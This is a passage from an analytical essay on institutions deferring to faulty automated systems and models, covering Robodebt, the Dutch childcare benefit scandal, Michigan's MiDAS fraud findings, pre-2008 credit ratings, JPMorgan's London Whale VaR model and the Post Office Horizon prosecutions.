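| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
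| Benefit received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$425 | A$425 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$175 |

The person owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$175, or A$2,275. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the bill to A$2,502.50. Even the averaged figures don't support that debt, because someone who really earned A$500 every fortnight could also have claimed A$425 in each of the first 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,525. The scheme didn't count this amount because it checked only for overpayments.

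Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explained on the blog Austaxpolicy that it is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially likely to be inaccurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

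The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, compared the scheme with the department's earlier practice. Officials had matched tax and benefit records for years, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers averaged income in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

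Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure was enough to create a debt unless the person disproved it. After the online system's full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

People had to account for wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Many former claimants had moved house. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the Commission concluded that the department could have expected to average the earnings of most of the others. Some people logged on and confirmed their correct annual earnings without any warning that the system would then average them. By late January 2017, 99,404 people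 had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

People could appeal against Robodebt notices to a tribunal, but few did. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) puts the share of Robodebt errors that tribunal members corrected at 0.05 per cent. The notices did not explain how the debt was calculated, so people had little to base an appeal on. In a Swedish student benefit programme, by contrast, case officers explained how they had calculated their figures and let people correct wrong information immediately.

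### What happened to the objections

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. A February 2015 briefing to ministers mentioned that new legislation would be needed. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was required. In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* of March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the social services department while officials were preparing that proposal.

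After newspapers ran many stories about false debts in December 2016 and January 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. The social services department supplied a new opinion from an in-house lawyer that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials provided the 2014 warning and claimed that a change in the scheme's design had dealt with it. The Royal Commission found that no such change had been made. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

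The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system had technical problems but that the debts it raised were accurate given the information available. Ministers and officials cited that report against critics for the next two years. The report protected their reputations as a risk score can protect a judge's, but this protection came from a watchdog that had relied on the department's own account.

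Tribunal members meanwhile kept cancelling debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department recalculated those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's earnings. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that the method was unlawful, and nobody asked for a final version. When a claimant named Masterton sued the government in 2019, the department reduced the debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

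The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected the method in September 2019. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged earnings that November. It also settled a second case, brought by a claimant named Amato, with a court declaration that averaged earnings could not establish a debt.

### Repayment and reform in Australia

The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), found that the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them and began refunding it in 2020. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the scheme cost the government A$565 million.

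A class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Some of them supported a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, and about 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

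People who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them, and anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027 and individually assessed ones from mid-2028, so some claimants will wait more than a decade after receiving a false debt.

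The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither of the two officials to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

Changes to the law have been slow. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also recommended that agencies explain these decisions in plain language and open their algorithms to independent experts. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia. But the attorney-general was not asked to develop a framework until July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

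The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. This requirement covers whether software may make a decision, not how it calculates the result, so it alone would not have stopped Robodebt from averaging earnings. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would also let officials override automated decisions. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own plan.

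Terry Carney is a law professor and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced a 2018 ruling. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

### Dutch reviewers who did not know why a file was flagged

The Dutch tax authority pays parents childcare benefit in advance and later reclaims any overpayment. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that developers trained the model on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model's risk factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The highest-scoring applications went to an employee for review.

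The employee received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. A reviewer who knows that the childcare hours don't match can check them and close the file. Without a reason, the reviewer has to search the whole file for anything irregular, already expecting to find something, so the review took real work but was a poor test of the model. Parents who asked what they had done wrong could not get an answer, because the employee didn't know either.

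The model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion. Many of those who suffered most were suspected because an anti-fraud team was investigating their childminding agency. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 such families, whose payments the authority had stopped without first establishing that they had done anything wrong.

A strict interpretation of the law ruined families financially. If a parent could not document part of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not show that they had paid the last €200 of their own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this interpretation for years, and lower courts followed its rulings even when judges thought the results harsh. In October 2019 the Council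 changed course and allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. The judges in these cases did not have the risk score before them and deferred instead to the tax authority and to one another.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. Managers set the advice aside, and it did not become public until 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which criticised ministers, officials, Parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million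 in 2021.

The government pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could happen.

### Fraud findings without an investigator in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further in October 2013 by letting software decide whether people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claimants' statements with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it averaged earnings. In *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described an "income-spreading" formula that divided a quarter's income evenly across its weeks. Someone who earned US$650 a week for four weeks and then claimed benefits for the other nine would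 appear to have earned US$200 every week and hidden it.

The process then ran as follows:

1. The software flagged the discrepancy.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. It applied a logic tree, a fixed series of if-then rules, to the answers. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply.
4. It sent a notice of the finding. If the person did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final.
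5. The agency recovered the money, plus penalties, from wages and tax refunds.

The questionnaires did not make clear that the agency suspected fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021). Both the questionnaires and the fraud findings named the agency's director under "authorized by", although in many cases no person had made the decision. The unit that sent files to the state's lawyers to oppose the cancellation of these debts in bankruptcy had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. When people phoned the collections team to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

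Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that the advice "went unheeded". The court could not establish which director had received it. The director in office from April 2014 switched off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. But in September a federal official wrote that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings, and the director replied that agency staff had found no such rule. Government Technology reported that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before the switch-off.

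Michigan's unemployment agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in its first review, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the widely quoted 93 per cent error rate. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a fuller review, which covered people who had not appealed their fraud penalties.

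| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff reversed 43,928 fraud findings in total, according to MIRS News Service. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency cautioned that in most of these cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The 93 per cent is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, and the share of people who owed nothing was much lower. The distinction still mattered greatly to claimants, because a fraud finding brought penalties of up to four times the overpayment.

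The table is also limited evidence of the value of investigators. It includes only cases that ended in a penalty, so it leaves out anyone an investigator cleared, and the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators. But investigators failed to stop roughly 9,900 unfounded accusations.

### Refunds and lawsuits in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced more than US$20.8 million in refunds in 2017. In a settlement it reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency also committed to the changes it had made since 2015, when it returned fraud decisions to trained staff.

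Compensation for the harm took longer. Grant Bauserman received a demand for US$19,910 from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in December 2014 and protested on time, but the agency took Bauserman's tax refund anyway. It later accepted that Bauserman had been eligible and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement a few months later.

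A federal lawsuit against the officials failed in June 2023, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted Geskey and the former director immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and had been able to appeal before the agency took any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that these protections were inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Claims against two of the contractors who had helped build MiDAS were still pending then.

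### How much of the deference came from opacity

Government lawyers identified what was wrong with Robodebt from a description of the idea, before the online system existed, so seeing the problem did not require understanding complex software. The senior officials who knew of that advice kept using a method they had good reason to think was unlawful, because the promised savings depended on it. They were not deferring to the system in the sense of believing its answers.

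Others did defer, but mostly to people. The Ombudsman accepted the department's account, and ministers cited the Ombudsman. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme, did not realise that the advice was misleading, and that the anti-corruption commission blamed this on departmental shortcomings. Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority is supposed to end with someone who has the evidence, but here some of the people who had it kept it from the next person in the chain.

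Opacity mattered more to the people who received the debts than to officials. If the letters had shown A$500 of earnings in a fortnight when the person had no job, many more recipients would have spotted the mistake. Publishing the formula would probably have led to more appeals and an earlier court case, but it would not have changed the minds of officials who already understood it.

Putting the burden of proof on claimants did more damage than the averaging formula. If officers had been required to confirm each debt with payslips or an employer, they would have caught most of the false debts before anyone received a bill, even with the same formula. The department had worked roughly that way until 2015, but payslip checks take staff time, and the budget forecast assumed little human involvement. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view that removing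 the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did".

MiDAS also followed rules that its designers could read, and the discretion had moved to the people who wrote them. Only the Dutch system was too complex for its own reviewers to understand, and even there a full explanation of each score would have left the all-or-nothing repayments in place. In all three countries, silence or a missing document counted against the claimant. A judge must act before a risk score affects a defendant, whereas a Robodebt demand or a MiDAS fraud finding took effect unless someone intervened. This may explain much of the contrast with the American courts, where officials so often ignored the software.

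### Which failures get an inquiry

Inquiries can uncover evidence that researchers rarely see. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, and no interview study would have found the unfinished legal advice of 2018. But governments hold inquiries into disasters, so inquiries are a poor guide to how often agencies rely too heavily on software. The British inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon accounting system has the same limitation.

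Inquiries that examine only scandals cannot show how much human checks matter. Suppose 100 agencies automate the recovery of overpayments. Of the 30 that drop human checks, six cause a scandal; of the 70 that keep them, two do. Inquiries into the eight scandals would find missing checks in six, or 75 per cent, even though 24 of the 30 agencies that dropped checks had no scandal. Measuring the effect of the checks requires comparing 6 in 30 with 2 in 70, and therefore information about 92 agencies that nobody investigated. Some of those may also have made serious mistakes that never came to light, since even Robodebt continued for years after the first complaints.

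Inquiries also try to establish who was responsible, so witnesses have a reason to testify that they relied on other people's assurances or did not understand the system. Documents from the time are better evidence of what the witnesses believed.

The most useful comparisons are with the same agency when people made the decisions. In Australia, the older procedure used much the same data without causing a comparable scandal, although nobody had examined its debts as closely. In Michigan, judges hearing appeals reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, after staff had taken over fraud findings from the software. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the agency's overall error rate was probably lower. But a lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that staff were now applying many of the same abusive standards as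 the automated system.

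## Financial models that banks, investors and regulators trusted too far

Banks and investors can lose their own money when they trust a bad model, so they have more reason to check one than a welfare agency whose mistakes fall on claimants. Some have still relied on faulty models at enormous cost. Researchers and investigators have documented in detail how this happened with the credit ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis and with a risk model at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

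### Why correlation mattered

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a debt is to go unpaid, or how much its holders can expect to lose. Before 2008, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated securities that banks and finance companies had created by dividing large pools of home loans into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and holders of the highest lose money only after defaults have wiped out all the tranches below it.

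The safety of the top tranche depends on how likely the loans are to default together. Suppose two loans of equal size, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, back two bonds. The junior bond absorbs the first default, so the senior bond loses money only if both loans default. If the loans are independent, the chance that both default is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they always default together, it is 10 per cent, and the senior bond is no safer than either loan.

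For cases in between, the agencies came to use Gaussian copula models, which treat each borrower's financial health as a draw from a bell curve. In this example, a borrower defaults if the draw falls in the lowest 10 per cent of the curve, and the correlation sets how closely the two borrowers' draws move together.

| Correlation | Chance that both loans default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% |
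| 0.8 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

An agency that assumed a correlation of 0.3 when the real figure was 0.8 would understate the senior bond's risk by more than half. With hundreds of loans, the error can be far larger.

### Two groups that rated the same mortgages

Much of the damage came from repackaging mortgage securities. Banks pooled the middle tranches of many such securities and divided the pool into new tranches. The result was a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and most of each one could get the top rating, AAA. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses on these CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its tally of crisis losses.

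MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, used 87 interviews and documents from the time to study how agencies rated mortgage securities and CDOs. At each of the three agencies, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs, which had originally contained corporate debt. When CDOs began to contain mortgage securities, the CDO group took its colleagues' ratings as given and fed them into the model it used for companies. Standard & Poor's also kept the correlation of 0.3 that it used for companies in the same industry. It had chosen that number partly so that its new software would produce ratings similar to those from its older method.

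Each group was following its normal practice, but together they counted the benefits of diversification twice. A pool of mortgages from across the country is safer than a pool from one town, and the first group's ratings already reflected this. The main remaining risk was a nationwide fall in house prices, which would hit all the securities at once. Combining the securities could do little to reduce that risk, but the second group's model treated the combination as much safer than its parts.

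Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one rating agency applied the simplest version of the Gaussian copula to the underlying mortgages, out of curiosity. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between the securities. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even 0.5 would have made CDOs built from middling tranches unprofitable. But the specialists were not responsible for rating these products at the time and thought their method simplistic, so they never wrote up the result.

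The agencies also badly misjudged how often individual securities would fail. MacKenzie compares the three-year default rates that Standard & Poor's assumed in June 2006 with the actual rates by July 2009 for American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007. These securities contained loans to riskier borrowers.

| Rating | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
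| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

A better correlation figure would not have corrected these assumptions.

Another explanation is that the agencies wanted fees. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency, and emails released by a Senate subcommittee in 2010 show concern about market share. MacKenzie accepts that this motive is very hard to weigh against the others, but gives reasons to think the division of labour mattered too. The figure of 0.3 looked cautious when Standard & Poor's chose it in 2001. An estimate from mortgage losses between 1995 and 2002 was only 0.06. The agencies also rated CDOs made from other corporate CDOs, and because a single group handled this work, it did analyse the underlying debts. Its stricter method made these products less profitable, and their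 market stayed much smaller. Fees alone cannot easily explain why the agencies were careful with one product and not the other. Convenience may explain some of the difference, since tracing a mortgage CDO back to its individual loans would have taken an enormous amount of computing.

### Investors who had to follow the ratings

Many investors had little choice about using ratings. According to 2007 research cited by MacKenzie, more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations incorporated them, and 74 per cent of the American fund managers studied were not allowed to buy some or all investments below a minimum rating. Banks could also hold less capital against highly rated securities. Fund managers could refuse to buy a security if they doubted its AAA rating, but they often could not buy an unrated bond they trusted. In June 2006 a market participant told MacKenzie that ratings constrained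 some investors and that "we're in the business of exploiting that".

Buyers of the middle tranches had once provided an independent check on the loans. They would lose money fairly early if borrowers defaulted, so some built their own models and asked for the records of individual loans. As late as 2003, they might get a week to study those records. If they disliked what they found, they could demand changes to the pool before buying.

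In 2005 and 2006, CDOs bought about 90 per cent of new BBB-rated tranches. The people who assembled these CDOs earned fees for completing deals and often had less than a day to examine what they bought. Some still tried to avoid the worst lenders, but they could not avoid subprime securities altogether. The most careful buyers had therefore largely left the market when mortgage lending was at its most reckless.

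Buyers of the top tranches almost never asked for the loan records. One interviewee called these buyers "people who don't want to think". They fit MacKenzie's certainty trough because they relied on the ratings but had no part in producing them.

### A formula that its users distrusted

Salmon's Wired article *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street* (2009) put much of the blame for the financial crisis on the Gaussian copula formula. According to Salmon, people largely ignored warnings about the formula's limits because it was making them so much money.

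MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, found that many of the specialists who built and used these models had disliked them before the crisis. Of the eight "quants", or financial modellers, interviewed at that time, five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of those opinions were negative. Three of the four critics had helped develop it. A common complaint was that the model fitted market prices only if users entered a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool. The correlation is supposed to be a property of the pool, so it should be the same for every tranche.

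The modellers kept using the model because the rest of the bank depended on it. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for $100 million and the model values the bank's obligations at $95 million. If the accountants accept that value, the trader can record a $5 million profit that day, which counts towards this year's bonus. Otherwise the bank may spread the profit over ten years, by which time the trader will almost certainly have left.

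Accountants and auditors most readily accepted values from the model that everyone else used. Risk controllers also used it to decide whether traders had protected the bank against price changes. A monthly service compared valuations across banks, so anyone using an unusual model would stand out.

A bank could have lost money by using a better model. One modeller explained that as long as other banks set prices with the Gaussian copula, trades based on a more accurate model would look like mistakes, perhaps for years. JPMorgan's modellers developed the version that became the market standard, but the bank adopted it internally only about a year later, because everyone else had.

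In this case people deferred to a model they did not believe. Their reasons also help explain why the prospect of losses did not make banks more careful. If a valuation proved wrong, the bank would bear the loss after the trader had collected the bonus.

The few interviews are evidence against the idea that a formula misled its users, though they do not show that the modellers foresaw the crisis. The modellers' objections mostly concerned the model's theory and its fit to market prices, rather than the danger of mass mortgage defaults. The rating specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 had used the same family of models, so the formula could have helped the agencies see the danger if they had applied it to the mortgages themselves.

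### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work much like insurance against borrowers' defaults. The losses came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its London traders took positions so large that they moved the market, and the trades became known as the London Whale trades. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges.

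The office had a limit of $95 million on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day in ordinary markets. It exceeded this limit on 16 January 2012. Two weeks later the bank approved a new VaR model for the office. For 27 January, the old model put the office's VaR at $132 million and the new one at $66 million.

The traders could argue that the old model overstated risk. Losses should have exceeded its figure on about 5 days in 100, and according to Patrick Hagan, who designed the new model, they had not exceeded it once in the previous year. But internal emails show that the traders also wanted lower risk figures to reduce the capital the bank had to hold against their positions.

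Hagan worked with the traders, had never designed a value-at-risk (VaR) model before and felt rushed. Hagan had no money for a proper database and typed data into several spreadsheets every trading day. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the bank's own report on the losses, which describes copying and pasting from one spreadsheet to another.

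One spreadsheet formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives a rise of 9.5 per cent, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8 per cent. The bank concluded in its report that the error probably halved the measured volatility, which made the positions look safer than they were.

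The bank's Model Review Group noticed that the manual process was prone to error and asked for plans to fix this and other problems. It approved the model before anyone had carried out the plans, and nobody ever did. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but did not do so properly here. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that the reviewers had asked why the new figures were so much lower. The bank left the limit at $95 million despite a recommendation to cut it to $70 million to match the new model. By the end of March, the face value of the office's credit derivatives had tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

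Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. The office's chief market risk officer told a colleague that the figures looked like "garbage". A senior modeller replied that $33 billion of new positions explained the latest increase in the estimate, but the traders disputed this too. The estimate came close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since it assumed severely stressed markets and the traders kept adding to their positions afterwards. Even so, the office received it in early March, before some of the most damaging trades.

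The office showed clear selective adherence, accepting a model that made its positions look safe and attacking those that did not. Others trusted the model too far. Senior managers let the new VaR figure satisfy the old limit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's federal supervisor, received copies of emails about the change and asked no questions. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reported that investors saw an average VaR of $67 million for the first quarter, which the bank revised to $129 million the following month.

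An OCC official believed that the traders would have had to cut their risk if the bank had not hurried the approval. This is plausible but uncertain, because the bank let the traders carry on when they broke limits based on other measures. By mid-April, one of those measures was more than 1,000 per cent over its limit.

### Reviewing the model instead of the case

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan approved the model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on managing model risk (SR 11-7). It called for a better kind of review, called effective challenge. This is critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea.

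JPMorgan's reviewers had enough expertise to find serious faults, but their findings did not stop the bank from using the model. According to CFO, a business magazine, the bank's own investigators found that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. The rating specialists who calculated a correlation of 0.8 also had expertise, but they were not responsible for the ratings that their result called into question.

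Effective challenge examines the model itself, whereas a judge, caseworker or loan officer reviews individual decisions. Suppose a lender's model wrongly treats irregular pay as missing income in 2,000 of 100,000 applications. If 40 loan officers share the work equally, each sees about 50 of these errors among 2,500 applications and may think they are unrelated. A reviewer who compares results by type of income can see all 2,000 together, and correcting the model prevents the error in every later case.

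But a model review would not reveal that one applicant's file contains another person's unpaid debt. A loan officer might notice the error, or the applicant might point it out. An institution therefore needs to review both the model and individual cases, and the rate at which loan officers override the model is not evidence that anyone has challenged the model itself.

Model review is especially useful when an error affects many cases in the same way, as income averaging did in Robodebt. Government lawyers found the fault before the scheme began but had no power to stop it. Their experience suggests that the authority to act on an error can be harder for reviewers to get than the expertise to find it.

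### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models.

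SR 26-2 says that banks should generally test a model before using it, but that an urgent business need may make this impossible. In that case, it recommends explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned and restricting or closely monitoring its use. JPMorgan could have called its need urgent in January 2012, but it kept the old VaR limit when it adopted the new model, which let traders take more risk rather than less.

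The new guidance also covers opaque models from outside suppliers. A bank may never receive the code or data behind such a model, but it should still learn broadly how the model works and compare its outputs with later results. This is close to what computational reliabilism recommends.

The guidance does not apply to simple arithmetic or to fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank formula as simple as Robodebt's might therefore not count as a model, even though simple rules can do great harm. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still count, because its spreadsheets applied a statistical method.

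The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The agencies excluded them because they consider both new and quickly changing. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control these systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

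The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that rules written for statistical models suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed them without replacing them. It expects examiners to keep asking banks who challenges their AI systems. They probably will, but an examiner who finds the answer weak can no longer criticise the bank on the basis of the guidance alone.

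### Testing whether challenge works

To judge whether effective challenge works, it would be more useful to know how often reviewers delay, restrict or reject a model, and whether the models they approve then perform as expected, than how many reviews they complete. JPMorgan's reviewers completed theirs, but in November 2012 the OCC concluded that the bank's management of its VaR models was weak and unsafe, and that it had not properly reviewed several of them. The OCC reached this conclusion only after the losses, so it is not evidence of how well other banks' reviewers were doing.

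Supervisors can check some models more regularly through backtesting, in which a bank compares each day's trading result with the loss its value-at-risk (VaR) model predicted. If losses exceed the prediction on too many days, the capital the bank must hold automatically increases. *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reports that JPMorgan's losses exceeded its regulatory VaR on two days in the second quarter of 2025, once by as much as 50 per cent. These were the fifth and sixth such days in nine months, and they triggered the bank's first capital add-on in three years.

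The test does not depend on a reviewer's courage or standing, and it makes an overly optimistic model expensive. It can't show whether JPMorgan's reviewers did a bad job, because even a good model sometimes fails in unusually volatile markets. It also works only when there are many results and they arrive quickly. A mortgage can take years to default, and a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications has no daily profit or loss to check the summaries against.

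## Courts that relied on computer evidence, risk scores and chatbots

To catch errors in the computer systems they rely on, courts depend on opposing lawyers to dispute the evidence, judges to give written reasons and higher courts to correct mistakes. These checks work only if someone involved in the case can find out that the computer was wrong. Courts have no test like the one available to a bank, which can compare its risk model with each day's trading results.

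### Missing money at the Post Office

In 1999 the Post Office, a British state-owned company, began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to repay any money that went missing. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office itself often prosecuted the subpostmaster, without involving the police. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a computer that was not working properly.

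Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. The judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money. But the jury also had to consider the prosecution's argument that Horizon was a tried and tested system that thousands of post offices had used for years. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison.

A hypothetical network of 10,000 branches shows the flaw in that argument. In one year, 20 subpostmasters steal enough to cause a large shortfall, and software faults create a false shortfall at another 20 branches. The system is right about 99.8 per cent of branches but wrong about half of the shortfalls. Prosecutors see only the shortfalls, so the system's accuracy at thousands of other branches reveals very little about whether the shortfall in a particular case is real.

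### A presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office complained to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that prosecutions could fail on this technical requirement. The Law Gazette reports that the Commission recommended repeal in 1997, concluding that section 69 "serves no useful purpose". The Commission reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes, but faults in the Post Office's Horizon system were often neither.

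The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In theory, a defendant needs only some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the system worked. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, told the ministry that defendants had struggled to get system logs and error reports, according to Computer Weekly. Another Computer Weekly article describes subpostmasters having to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when all they could point to was the shortfall itself. Robodebt similarly made people disprove a debt without showing them how it arose.

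### What judges and the inquiry found

In December 2019 the High Court, ruling on a civil claim by 555 subpostmasters, found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly or to disclose them, and had proceeded as if the accused had to prove that no money was missing. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute instead of waiting for individual appeals.

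The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, also found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system could produce errors, while the company maintained that its data was always accurate. He left individual blame for later. Police said at the end of November 2026 that they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

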